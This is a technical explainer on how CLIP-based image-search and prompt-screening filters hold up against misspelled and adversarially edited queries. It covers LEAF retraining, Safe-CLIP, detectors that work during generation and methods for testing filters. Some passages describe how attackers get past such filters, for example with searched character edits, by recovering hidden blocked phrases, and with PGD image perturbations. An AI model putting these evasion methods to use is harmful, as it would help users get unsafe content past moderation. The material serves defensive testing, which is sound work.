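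Recall on MS-COCO also differs from a filter's miss rate because the benchmark counts only one picture as correct for each caption, although others often fit just as well. In *ECCV Caption* (2022), human reviewers judged 21,995 of 43,200 candidate caption-picture pairs to be matches. The resulting dataset lists 8.47 times as many matching pictures as MS-COCO for the same captions.

Many of the failures in the retrieval test may be harmless. If someone searches for a group photo and CLIP returns a different group photo, Recall@1 counts an error that they wouldn't notice. This makes CLIP look worse than it is on both correct and edited captions, so the effect on the difference between them is unclear.

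A moderator needs to find every unwanted picture, so one fitting result isn't enough. Suppose a collection contains 50 unwanted pictures and the moderator checks the first 100 results. A correct query brings up 45 of them and an edited query brings up 30, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 40%. If the top result is an unwanted picture both times, a measure based only on whether the first result fits would show no change. To measure the miss rate, a tester has to know which pictures in the collection are unwanted, and MS-COCO's labels don't identify them.

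The team reports recall for the first result and the first five, but a moderator may check a hundred or more. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, the results for original and altered queries overlapped more in longer lists. Some pictures that drop out of the first five will still be in the first hundred, so a moderator who checks that many may miss fewer pictures than these figures suggest.

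### Typos that nobody chose

*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* is a better guide than the retrieval test to what happens when a moderator mistypes a query. It uses 190 queries from TRECVID, a series of video search evaluations, and about a million still frames from online videos.

Swapping letters, replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, or changing punctuation left the results fairly similar, though not identical. Even adding a full stop to the end of a query changed them.

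Rewording had a much larger effect than typing errors. Paraphrases, synonyms and queries cut down to their keywords all brought up quite different pictures. A moderator who spells everything correctly can therefore still miss pictures that another description would have found, so it is worth trying several. However, this study compares lists of results only with each other, not with a record of the right answers, so a changed list may be just as good as the original.

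A typo does more damage when it falls on the only informative word. *SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied searches in which someone photographs an object with a phone and types a short question about it. The study used 1,145 questions, such as "What kind of plant is this?", and 9,085 captioned pictures. Fixed rules inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letters in the word that named the subject, turning "car" into "csr", for example, without any search for the most damaging edit.

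When CLIP ViT-L/14 compared only the question with the captions, these typos reduced Recall@1 from 14.6% to 5.6%. This relative drop of more than 60% is larger than the one that two deliberately chosen edits caused for the same model on MS-COCO. Recall started low because the questions were vague, and a vague question has little left to match once its key word is damaged. An MS-COCO caption usually mentions several things that can still identify the picture. A moderator's one- or two-word search is probably more like a *SnapBench* question than an MS-COCO caption.

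When CLIP used the photograph as well as the question, the same typos reduced Recall@1 only from 49.5% to 45.0%. Retrieval depended mostly on the photograph, and the question often made it worse. Across 16 models, adding the question lowered Recall@1 by an average of 11 points, because a question about a flower raises the scores of all flowers.

This protection depended on an undamaged photograph. When Chen and colleagues tested six combinations of a damaged photograph and a damaged question, CLIP's Recall@1 fell by an average of 26.6 points, although the losses from each kind of damage alone added up to only 5.3. A moderator with a clear example of the unwanted material can avoid the spelling problem by searching with that picture alone, but a blurred or cropped example is less reliable.

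## 2025 and 2026: retraining the text encoder, and other repairs

In the June 2025 paper that included the retrieval test, Abad Rocamora and colleagues also introduced LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), a way to make CLIP's text encoder less sensitive to changed characters. Other teams have tried to make CLIP itself safer, or to check prompts and pictures in ways that depend less on spelling.

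### How LEAF trains the encoder

LEAF does for text what FARE does for images, but its search looks for a damaging edit to a caption instead of a damaging change to a picture. With f₀ for the original encoder and f for the new one, the quantity to reduce for a caption S is

L(S) = max ‖f(S′) − f₀(S)‖², over all texts S′ that are at most k edits from S and contain no new English words.

If L(S) is small, a misspelled query gets almost the same embedding that ordinary CLIP gives the correctly spelled query, so its scores with all pictures stay similar. An operator could therefore replace the text encoder and keep the stored picture embeddings.

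The search is the expensive part, because training repeats it for every caption. In a caption of 40 characters, an edit can replace any of the 40 or insert something into any of the 41 gaps around them. Charmer, the team's earlier search method, tries all 81 places and then every character of the alphabet in the most promising ones. With 20 such places and only 26 letters, that makes 601 texts for one caption, and longer captions need more. LEAF tries a fixed number in two steps:

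1. It picks 50 random places, tries a space in each, and keeps the place where the space moves the embedding furthest.
2. It tries 50 random characters in that place and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest.

LEAF's search needs 100 texts for every caption, whatever its length, so a graphics processor can handle a whole batch of captions at once. With the small ViT-B/32 model, the search took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 captions, compared with 15 seconds for the faster version of Charmer and 118 seconds for the stronger one. After a short training run, the encoder sorted 59.8% of edited news items correctly with LEAF, almost as many as the 60.2% with the stronger Charmer.

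The team trained the final models on 80,000 captions from DataComp's smallest pool, going through them 30 times (18,750 batches) with one edit per caption. At the speeds for ViT-B/32, the searches alone would take about 17 hours with LEAF and almost 26 days with the stronger Charmer. Larger encoders take longer, but the team trained each of them on only one graphics processor. The trained models are public, and C4DT's *LEAF*, a project page last edited in March 2026, also lists the training and evaluation procedures.

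The team also tried training on random edits, without the search. This raised accuracy on edited news items from 44.5% to 54.4%, compared with about 63% for the full method. Training on random edits therefore gives roughly half the benefit, which may be enough for a moderator's search tool. Searching for edits during training matters more for prompt screening, which has to withstand deliberately chosen edits.

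### What LEAF restores

The table compares Recall@1 before and after retraining. The program searched for new edits against each retrained model rather than reusing edits that had worked on the original.

| Model | No edit: original | No edit: retrained | One edit: original | One edit: retrained | Two edits: original | Two edits: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 49.11% | 48.71% | 37.31% | 45.06% | 30.66% | 40.22% |
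| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 58.64% | 56.80% | 47.81% | 52.97% | 39.26% | 49.31% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 60.64% | 55.98% | 47.93% | 52.30% | 37.51% | 48.71% |

For ViT-L/14, retraining recovered about two thirds of the recall lost to one edit and half of the recall lost to two, even though LEAF trained only on single edits. For ViT-g/14, retraining recovered only a third of the recall lost to one edit, partly because recall on correct captions had fallen by almost five points.

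In the test that sorted news items by comparing them with pictures, retraining the text encoder raised accuracy after one edit from 44.5% to 63.3%. Both figures are for a model with an image encoder trained using FARE. When the team compared the items with phrases such as "Business News", which is closer to prompt screening, accuracy after one edit rose from 17.9% to 34.7%. That is above the 25% expected from guessing among four subjects, but far below the 53.5% that the retrained encoder reached on unedited items.

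LEAF did worse on film reviews. When the retrained ViT-L/14 classified reviews as positive or negative, its accuracy under the most damaging edit was 31.0%, up from 13.7% before retraining but still below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the edits may have changed the reviews' meaning, but an operator shouldn't expect LEAF to make a filter immune to a determined user.

LEAF also reduces how far an edit moves a caption's embedding. After one edit, the mean cosine similarity between the original and altered captions was 0.87, compared with 0.56 for ordinary CLIP. The next table applies these similarities to the earlier example, in which a correctly spelled query scores 0.28 with a picture of a bicycle and the filter's threshold is 0.24. As before, it assumes that the edit adds nothing of its own to the score (r · x = 0).

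| Edits | Mean cosine: original encoder | Mean cosine: LEAF | Bicycle's score: original encoder | Bicycle's score: LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.156 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.093 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.057 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.036 | 0.138 |

After one edit, the filter now narrowly catches the bicycle. The cosine has to be at least 0.86, and LEAF's cosines have a spread of about 0.05 around their mean. If they follow a bell curve, about four in ten captions would still fall below the threshold. An r · x of 0.02 would reduce that to fewer than two in ten, and r · x may well be that high, since even unrelated captions and pictures tend to have cosines above zero. After two edits, the filter still misses the bicycle unless r · x is at least 0.05.

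These scores are estimates because the team measured the similarity between two captions, not between a caption and a picture. Retraining also moves the embeddings of correct captions slightly, so the starting score may no longer be exactly 0.28, and an operator would have to set the threshold again.

Prompt screening can tolerate a larger drop in similarity if the blocked phrases are close to what users type. In the earlier example, a prompt identical to a blocked phrase had a similarity score of 1, but one edit lowered it to 0.56, below the filter's threshold of 0.6. With LEAF, the same prompt would score 0.87 after one edit and 0.73 after two, so the filter would block both versions.

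When Stable Diffusion 1.5 used LEAF's encoder on captions with two edits, its pictures fitted the original captions better, and the average score for fit rose from 22.96 to 25.23. This helps users who mistype, but it also makes an altered prompt more likely to produce the picture its author wanted. A service that gives LEAF to its image generator should therefore upgrade its prompt filter as well.

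### What the retraining costs

The rule against new English words helped preserve image recognition accuracy during LEAF training. With FARE's image encoder and the original text encoder, ViT-L/14 recognised 74.7% of ImageNet pictures. That fell to 72.6% after LEAF training with the rule and to 65.5% after training without it.

Without the rule, the search can turn "bear" into "beer", and training then makes the encoder give both words similar embeddings. The team found that the embeddings of the ten ImageNet categories it checked had moved closer together. Dropping the rule raised accuracy on edited news items from about 63% to 66.3%, but that gain of about three points doesn't make up for the seven points lost in recognising pictures.

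The rule depends on a dictionary, though. "Smurf" is not in the team's word list, so the search may change "surf" to "smurf", and training then teaches the encoder to treat "smurf" as if it meant "surf". Content filters often have to recognise slang and names that a general dictionary leaves out. An operator should check that LEAF hasn't merged such words with ordinary ones, or add them to the list before training.

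Replacing only the text encoder lowered ImageNet accuracy modestly, from 76.4% to 73.4% for ViT-L/14, from 77.2% to 77.0% for ViT-H/14, and from 77.8% to 76.3% for ViT-g/14. The models in the retrieval table lost more because the team had retrained both encoders. For ViT-g/14, retraining the image encoder alone lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.0 points, which the team attributes partly to a smaller batch size. So retraining the image encoder probably also caused most of the drop in recall on correct captions. The paper doesn't report recall for models with only a retrained text encoder, although an image search would most likely use that version.

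### Tests by others, and gaps

*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* tested LEAF's ViT-H/14 on everyday query changes. LEAF retrains on stray symbols and letters, but its model was also among the steadiest when the researchers swapped letters, introduced neighbouring-key typos or changed punctuation. Rewording a query or cutting it down to keywords still changed the model's results considerably, which is unsurprising because LEAF never trains on whole-word changes.

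Another steady model in that study replaced CLIP's text encoder with a large language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It handled paraphrases somewhat better than the others but did badly when queries contained only keywords, which is how many people search. The study didn't check whether results were right, so it doesn't show which model would find more unwanted pictures.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test edits to text and pictures together. Someone who can change both might get past a model that withstands either change alone. The researchers also left out attacks that replace whole words, and did not test LEAF on unsafe pictures or in a working prompt filter.

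Much of the later work on retraining CLIP has returned to the image encoder. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) measure how the text encoder's output responds to small changes in its input. They then penalise the image encoder most for moving embeddings in those directions, because such movements are likely to change what a picture seems to mean. On 16 datasets, their version of ViT-B/32 recognised 35.1% of altered pictures on average, compared with 29.3% for FARE, and it was also better on unaltered ones. But neither this method nor the one in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* changes the text encoder, so a misspelled query's embedding moves as far as before.

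### Choosing among other repairs

Retraining the text encoder is one of several repairs, and some of the others solve different problems.

| Repair | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| LEAF | Queries and prompts with a few changed characters | Rewording and altered pictures |
| Cleaning and correcting the text | Stray symbols and common typos | Typos that form another word, and carefully chosen edits |
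| Removing unsafe concepts from CLIP | Public search and image generation | A moderator's search, which it can make worse |
| Comparing prompts with sets of examples | Disguised prompts to an image generator | Image search |
| Detection during image generation | Prompts whose wording hides their subject | Image search and existing pictures |
| A vision-language model that inspects the picture | Any picture, however someone requested it | Altered pictures, and the cost of checking very large collections |

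Cleaning the text takes the least effort of these repairs and works with any encoder. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* suggests adding a step that puts queries into a standard form. Such a step could remove symbols from the middle of words and delete a final full stop, which affects searches but shouldn't. Removing the symbols would undo some of the edits in the 2025 retrieval test, many of which inserted a symbol or digit.

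When an edit replaces one letter with another, there is no obvious character to delete, and spelling correctors are unreliable against edits chosen to defeat them. A prompt filter could check both the original and the corrected text and refuse the prompt if either matches a blocked phrase. A wrong correction could not then hide a match, but it could still cause a false alarm. Cleaning should also work well with LEAF, since the encoder would only have to handle the errors that remain, but the combination would need testing.

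### Removing unsafe concepts from CLIP

Safe-CLIP, which Poppi and colleagues introduced in 2024, retrains CLIP so that unsafe texts and pictures get the embeddings of harmless ones. Its training examples, about 169,000 in total, each contain a harmless picture, its caption, and unsafe versions of both. Training moves the embeddings of the unsafe pair towards those of the harmless pair. An image search using the retrained model should then return harmless pictures even for an unsafe query.

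Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeR-CLIP* that Safe-CLIP's training makes the model worse at other tasks. Average accuracy on 11 image-recognition datasets was 74.3% for ordinary CLIP and 52.2% for Safe-CLIP. They give two reasons. Many of the harmless captions are poor substitutes for the unsafe ones, so training moves embeddings further than necessary. Training also treats every other harmless caption in a batch as a wrong answer, even those that would be sensible substitutes.

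Their own version, SafeR-CLIP, replaces each unsafe caption's assigned partner with the harmless caption that CLIP considers most similar. For an unsafe picture v with its unsafe caption t and the chosen harmless caption h, one part of the quantity to reduce is

log(1 + exp(cos(v, t) − cos(v, h))).

This falls as the picture moves away from its unsafe caption and towards the harmless one, and other captions no longer affect it. Training also starts with the pairs that are already most alike. SafeR-CLIP reached 60.2% on the same 11 datasets, 8 points above Safe-CLIP but 14 below ordinary CLIP. About half of the remaining gap may be unrelated to safety, because a version that the team trained further on only the harmless data scored 67.3%.

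Neither method is meant to resist character edits, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues included Safe-CLIP in some of their tests. After one edit, the mean cosine similarity between the original and altered captions was 0.72 for Safe-CLIP, better than ordinary CLIP's 0.56 but worse than LEAF's 0.87. On news items, though, Safe-CLIP was considerably less accurate than ordinary CLIP, with or without edits, so its greater stability did not make it better at telling subjects apart.

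A moderator has a stronger reason to avoid these models. Yousaf and colleagues mixed real unsafe photographs with harmless pictures and searched the collection with unsafe captions. When the unsafe photographs came from one nudity dataset, 99.6% of the pictures that ordinary CLIP retrieved were unsafe, compared with 43.1% for Safe-CLIP and 27.0% for SafeR-CLIP. This is the intended improvement for a public search engine, but it means that a moderator searching for unsafe pictures to delete will miss more of them.

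An operator may therefore need two models, one that avoids showing unsafe pictures to the public and an ordinary or LEAF-trained one that finds them for moderators.

### Comparing a prompt with sets of examples

In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang and colleagues try to make prompt screening harder to evade by comparing each prompt with sets of examples instead of individual blocked phrases.

One system leaves CLIP's text encoder unchanged and adds a small network that rearranges its embeddings so that harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart. It stores many labelled prompts in this new space. For each new prompt, it finds the nearest harmful and harmless examples, and a second small network turns the two distances into a safety score. Using both distances may help with altered prompts, which may no longer resemble any single blocked phrase but probably don't resemble ordinary harmless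 prompts either.

If the score is too low, the system still generates the picture but blurs the regions that contribute most to its similarity with the harmful examples. The researchers argue that if the system refused the prompt instead, users would learn exactly where the boundary is, which would help them search for a way past it. Users can also learn something from a blurred region, though less than from a clear yes or no. False alarms also do less harm, since the user still gets most of the picture.

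On four collections of sexual prompts, some of them written to evade filters, the system reduced the number of exposed body parts in the pictures by between 96.7% and 99.7%. Stable Diffusion's safety checker reduced it by between 71.2% and 74.7%, and Safe-CLIP by between 34.3% and 48.2%. The system's figures combine the effects of screening and blurring, so they don't show how many altered prompts the screening step caught. The added networks still depend on CLIP's original text encoder, so an edit that moves the encoder's output far enough may mislead them too. Using an encoder retrained with LEAF might help.

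### Detection during image generation

Some newer detectors monitor the image generation process rather than the prompt's text. Generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it gradually over, say, 50 steps. At every step, a network predicts which part of the current image is noise, and the prompt influences that prediction.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, trained a small classifier on the noise predicted at the fifth step. They found that plain and disguised versions of unsafe prompts had clearly different text embeddings but similar predicted noise, presumably because both led the generator towards the same kind of picture. They trained the classifier only on plain prompts, but it correctly classified 93.9% of the prompts in a test set with disguised ones and 91.0% in a set with plain ones.

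Half of the prompts in each set were harmless, which makes the method look better than it would in a real service, where most prompts are harmless. To catch 95% of unsafe prompts, the detector would have to block about 17% of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues also tested only three closely related versions of Stable Diffusion.

The detector in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how the prompt changes the generator's computation. Many generators perform each step twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference so the picture follows the prompt more closely. The detector records this difference inside the network at steps 5, 10 and 15, summarises it, and computes a risk score as a weighted sum. It needs only 144 examples of an unwanted subject and 256 harmless ones, and no disguised prompts. Stopping the generator after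 step 15 saves more than 60% of the time the picture would have taken.

Li and colleagues tested this detector and several earlier ones on five generators, setting each threshold so that 5% of harmless prompts caused a false alarm.

| Detector | What it examines | Unsafe prompts caught, range over five generators |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Text embeddings | 40% to 43% |
| GuardT2I | Text embeddings, which it turns back into plain language | 40% to 42% |
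| Yang and colleagues | Predicted noise | 76% to 91% |
| Li and colleagues | Difference that the prompt makes inside the generator | 92% to 96% |

Latent Guard, which was designed to recognise blocked ideas in any wording, missed more than half of these prompts. This supports the view that a filter shouldn't rely on text embeddings alone when users are trying to get past it. However, the comparison comes from the team that developed the best-performing method, and the prompts it used are different from ordinary prompts in which one or two characters have been changed.

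Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, most of the prompts a detector stops can be harmless. If 1 in 100 prompts is unsafe, a detector that catches 95% of the unsafe ones would stop 95 unsafe prompts and 495 harmless ones out of 10,000. An operator also needs a separate detector for each subject, and their false alarms add up. One way to reduce the effect of false alarms is to repair the picture. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) replaces unsafe parts during generation and accepts a replacement only if the picture still fits the prompt.

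All of these detectors need access to the generator's internal calculations, so they can't help someone who searches a collection of existing pictures, or a service that receives only the finished images from another company's generator.

### Vision-language models as moderators

A vision-language model can classify the finished picture without seeing the prompt, so the prompt's spelling doesn't matter. An operator can also describe a new rule in a sentence or two, where CLIP would need a phrase or a set of example pictures. But such models need a lot of computation per picture, which makes them hard to use on billions of images. They suit a second check of pictures for which a filter that needs less computation gives an uncertain result.

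Multimodal language models can share CLIP's weaknesses, because some, such as LLaVA, use its image encoder. Yousaf and colleagues gave LLaVA real unsafe photographs from a nudity dataset. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, 75.5% of its captions mentioned unsafe content. The share fell to 31.5% with Safe-CLIP's image encoder and to 25.4% with SafeR-CLIP's.

Those are good results for a service that writes captions for the public, but a moderator who relied on the same model would receive harmless descriptions of most of the pictures that needed attention. Anyone considering a moderation product of this kind has reason to ask which image encoder it uses and whether anyone has retrained that encoder to ignore unsafe content.

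## What a robustness test of a filter should measure

The studies of LEAF, FARE and the detectors that watch image generation used different pictures, alterations and measures. An operator therefore can't rank these repairs by their published percentages, and none of the percentages gives the miss rate of a particular product. Measuring that rate requires testing the product itself, in a way that matches how people will use it.

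### Who types the query, what they know and how often they can try

A test of a moderator's search tool should use mistakes that moderators make, ideally taken from the tool's own log, and assume the moderator makes one or two attempts. A test of prompt screening has to search for the most damaging edit to the prompt.

The results of such a search depend on what the attacker knows. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the public encoder but not the operator's stored pictures. The equivalent attacker in prompt screening has CLIP but not the list of blocked phrases. A test should also include a run with full knowledge of the filter, because attackers may discover what the operator keeps secret. Rando and colleagues recovered nearly all of Stable Diffusion's hidden phrases. LAION's detector caught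 28% of altered pictures before the search program had the whole detector, and none afterward.

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the measured miss rate depends on what the attack search targets. Their system steers an image generator away from unsafe pictures, using a small network that predicts from the half-finished picture how unsafe the result will be. The network missed 4% of unsafe cases with no attack, 9% when the search was aimed only at making the final picture unsafe, 13% when it was also aimed at fooling the network, and 17% when it targeted the complete system, including the part that steers. Han and Lee call the network robust, but its miss rate quadrupled, and a test using only the simplest search would have found about half the final rate.

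The number of attempts matters too. If each try gets past the filter with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |

A filter that stops 95% of attempts sounds strong, but someone who tries 20 times will probably get past it.

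Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose that 5% of prompts always get through in any spelling and the other 95% never do. The average is still 5%, but 20 attempts with the same prompt are no more likely to succeed than one. An operator can't tell from the average which case applies. The tester should therefore make as many attempts with each prompt as the service would allow, and record the share of prompts that got through at least once. A limit on attempts protects less when the filter runs on a public encoder, because an attacker can try thousands of edits on a private copy and submit only the best one.

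### Which rates to report

The most useful single figure is the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. The tester picks a false-alarm rate the operator can accept, say 1% of harmless prompts, and sets the threshold to match. The tester should then measure misses on a different set of prompts, since a threshold tuned on the test set will look better than it is.

A robustness test needs a fixed false-alarm rate, because otherwise a filter can appear robust by blocking almost everything. The harmless prompts in the test also need misspellings, because a filter that refused every misspelled prompt would catch every misspelled unsafe prompt but would also refuse harmless prompts from people who type badly.

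Image search has no threshold, so the tester instead fixes the number of results that moderators review. If they review the first hundred, the miss rate is the share of unwanted pictures that are not among those hundred.

The tester should measure misses on correctly spelled queries, on naturally misspelled ones, and on queries with the worst edit that a search can find. Let m₀ be the miss rate with correct spelling. Let mₖ be the share of unsafe queries for which the search finds a version that the filter misses, using at most k edits and counting the unedited query as one of the versions. The share of queries that the filter caught before the edit but missed after it is then

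(mₖ − m₀) / (1 − m₀).

A robustness test should report both the share of its catches that a filter loses when queries are edited and the share of edited queries it misses, because a buyer needs both. Suppose one filter misses 5% of correctly spelled queries and 24% after the worst edit. Its catches fall from 95 to 76 in every hundred, a loss of 20%. Another filter misses 50% before the edit and 55% after it, so its catches fall from 50 to 45, a loss of 10%. The second filter looks more robust by this measure, but it misses more than twice as many edited queries.

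The formula doesn't work for natural misspellings, because a random typo sometimes turns a miss into a catch. For these misspellings, the tester has to compare the results query by query.

The tester should also run the filter at the threshold its operator uses. Yang and colleagues compared prompt filters by accuracy and by AUROC, which is the probability that a filter scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random harmless one. OpenAI's Moderation API reached an AUROC of 91% but an accuracy of only 62%, on test sets where guessing would give 50%. It ranked the prompts well, but its cutoff was poorly placed for them. If the scores of unsafe and harmless prompts formed two bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff would have given an accuracy of about 83%. A buyer who saw only the AUROC would greatly overestimate the filter's accuracy at its default settings.

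An average over all queries can hide a subject that the filter hardly recognises, so a robustness test should report results by category. It should also report them by language. The tests of CLIP with misspelled queries used English, but many real errors in French involve accents, and changing one Chinese character can replace a whole word. The test should report results separately for one, two and three edits and include query length, since one edit changes a quarter of a four-letter word but very little of a long sentence.

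### Testing the encoder and the whole pipeline

Testing the encoder alone helps a developer find the cause of a failure. But what reaches the user also depends on the rest of the product, such as a word list, a spelling corrector, the image generator and a checker that examines the finished picture.

Suppose the prompt filter misses 30% of edited prompts, the generator still draws the unwanted subject for half of those, and the image checker misses 10% of unsafe pictures. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of 1.5% for edited prompts. But the checker's 10% miss rate was measured on ordinary pictures, and edited prompts may produce distorted ones. If the checker misses half of the distorted pictures, 7.5% of edited prompts succeed. Only a test that runs all the parts together can show which figure is right.

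Han and Lee also tested five earlier defences, each of which corrects the generator in a fixed way. With these defences, 21% to 30% of the pictures were unsafe under ordinary conditions, and 51% to 69% were unsafe when the attack began partway through generation. With Han and Lee's own system, which keeps checking, the share rose from 19% to between 28% and 48%. Someone who only types prompts into a website can't interfere partway through generation, so the result matters mainly for generators that people can download and run themselves.

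### How many items a test needs

A filter that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses among n unsafe items is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, the tester finds the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a filter misses none of 300 test items, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items with no misses, about 4,700 with one miss, or about 6,300 with two.

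The test items have to be separate cases. A hundred spellings of each of 30 prompts make 3,000 texts, but if the filter doesn't cover one of the 30 subjects, it may miss all hundred spellings of that prompt. Such a test measures how well the filter handles spelling changes much better than it measures the range of subjects the filter can catch. Copies of the same photograph cause the same problem in an image collection.

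The test also needs a large sample of harmless items. If a filter flags 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. A test that sets two filters to a 1% false-alarm rate may therefore be comparing one at 0.6% with another at 1.7%. Running both filters on the same harmless prompts reduces this risk.

High miss rates are much easier to measure than low ones. About 320 unsafe items are enough to estimate a miss rate of 30% to within 5 percentage points. A small test can therefore rule out a bad filter, but it can't show that a filter's miss rate is very low. The acceptable upper bound on the miss rate depends on how much harm a miss does, which is far greater for illegal pictures than for suggestive ones.

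### UnsafeBench: eleven kinds of unsafe picture

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench to measure how filters perform on different kinds of unsafe content. It tests image filters, so it can't measure the effect of a misspelled query. But it provides the labelled pictures, sorted by subject, that a test of image search needs.

The team took its 11 categories from OpenAI's 2022 content policy for the image generator DALL·E. It turned them into 158 search terms and collected 5,815 pictures from LAION-5B and 7,117 from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. Two members of the team labelled every picture as safe, unsafe or unclear, and a third decided where they disagreed. The team set aside the 2,786 unclear pictures, which left 10,146, of which 6,098 were safe and 4,048 unsafe.

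The labellers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of a filter's apparent errors may therefore be disputable labels, and small differences between filters mean little. The way the team found the pictures could also favour filters built on CLIP. They used LAION's search tool, which relies on CLIP, so the benchmark probably lacks pictures that CLIP fails to connect with their subject.

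Five of the eight classifiers in the study are conventional. Four use CLIP: Q16, MultiHeaded, Stable Diffusion's safety checker and LAION's NSFW detector. The fifth, NudeNet, is a nudity detector with a different network. The other three classifiers are the vision-language models LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V. For each picture, Qu and colleagues gave each of these models three differently worded instructions and took its majority answer.

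They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines misses and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. If a classifier catches C unsafe pictures, misses M and wrongly flags A harmless ones,

F1 = 2C / (2C + M + A).

The table gives the F1 scores of the four classifiers that cover the most categories, for real and AI-generated pictures together.

| Category | Q16 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA | GPT-4V |
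|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Harassment | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Violence | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Self-harm | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Sexual | not covered | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Shocking | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Illegal activity | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Deception | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Political | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
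| Health | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Spam | not covered | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

GPT-4V scored 0.71 overall but did much worse on hate than on sexual pictures, a difference a buyer could not see from the overall score. On sexual pictures, Stable Diffusion's checker scored 0.79, LAION's detector 0.74 and NudeNet 0.62, but Qu and colleagues found that these three cover few or none of the other categories. All eight classifiers date from 2024 or earlier, so newer vision-language models may do better.

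F1 can't replace the miss rate, as the results for hateful pictures show. Q16 has a higher F1 than GPT-4V, but it missed 30.6% of the hateful pictures, while GPT-4V missed 14.4%. GPT-4V scored lower because it wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless pictures, compared with 16.6% for Q16. An operator who worries most about misses might therefore choose the classifier with the lower F1. Because the false-alarm rates differ so much, these figures don't show which classifier would miss fewer hateful pictures at the same false-alarm rate. Together they missed 58 hateful pictures, some of which contained well-known neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols.

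A filter's score also depends on whether the pictures are real or AI-generated. On sexual pictures, Stable Diffusion's checker scored 0.83 for real ones and 0.73 for AI-generated ones, and LAION's detector scored 0.78 and 0.68. MultiHeaded, which was trained on AI-generated pictures, scored higher on those (0.82) than on real ones (0.69). A test of a filter for a picture generator therefore needs generated pictures, preferably from the same generator.

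Qu and colleagues suspected that artistic styles and grids of small pictures caused some of the misses. They took 17 real unsafe pictures that the filters had recognised and produced 153 variations by making the pictures look increasingly like oil paintings or rearranging them into grids. The filters generally recognised fewer as the changes became stronger. This supports the explanation, but the test doesn't measure how often such misses happen in practice, because it used few pictures and only ones the filters had initially recognised.

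GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 when the team simply asked whether a picture was safe, and 0.68 and 0.71 with more detailed instructions. A test result for a vision-language model therefore applies only to the instruction used. GPT-4V also cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per 1,000 pictures, so checking all 5.85 billion pairs in LAION-5B would have cost about $117 million.

### Telling a robust filter from a weak test

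Qu and colleagues altered pictures slightly, using random noise and three search methods. FGSM changes the picture once, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. PGD repeats such steps up to 100 times. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that reverses the classifier's decision. The table gives the share of real pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly after these changes.

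| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100% | 49.7% | 17.0% | 0.2% | 41.7% |
| MultiHeaded | 100% | 70.7% | 32.1% | 0.1% | 50.7% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 100% | 60.3% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 41.3% |
| LAION detector | 99.9% | 60.3% | 42.3% | 0.1% | 50.7% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 16.3% | 47.2% | 56.3% |
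| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 45.8% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

A robustness test should count a picture as caught only if the filter recognises every altered version that any of the tested searches produces, because a determined attacker will choose the search that works best. Qu and colleagues compare the classifiers by their averages across searches and call NudeNet the most vulnerable. That ranking is of little use to an operator facing such an attacker, because PGD defeated all five conventional classifiers almost completely. The 50.7% average for LAION's detector mainly reflects the inclusion of random noise and weaker searches.

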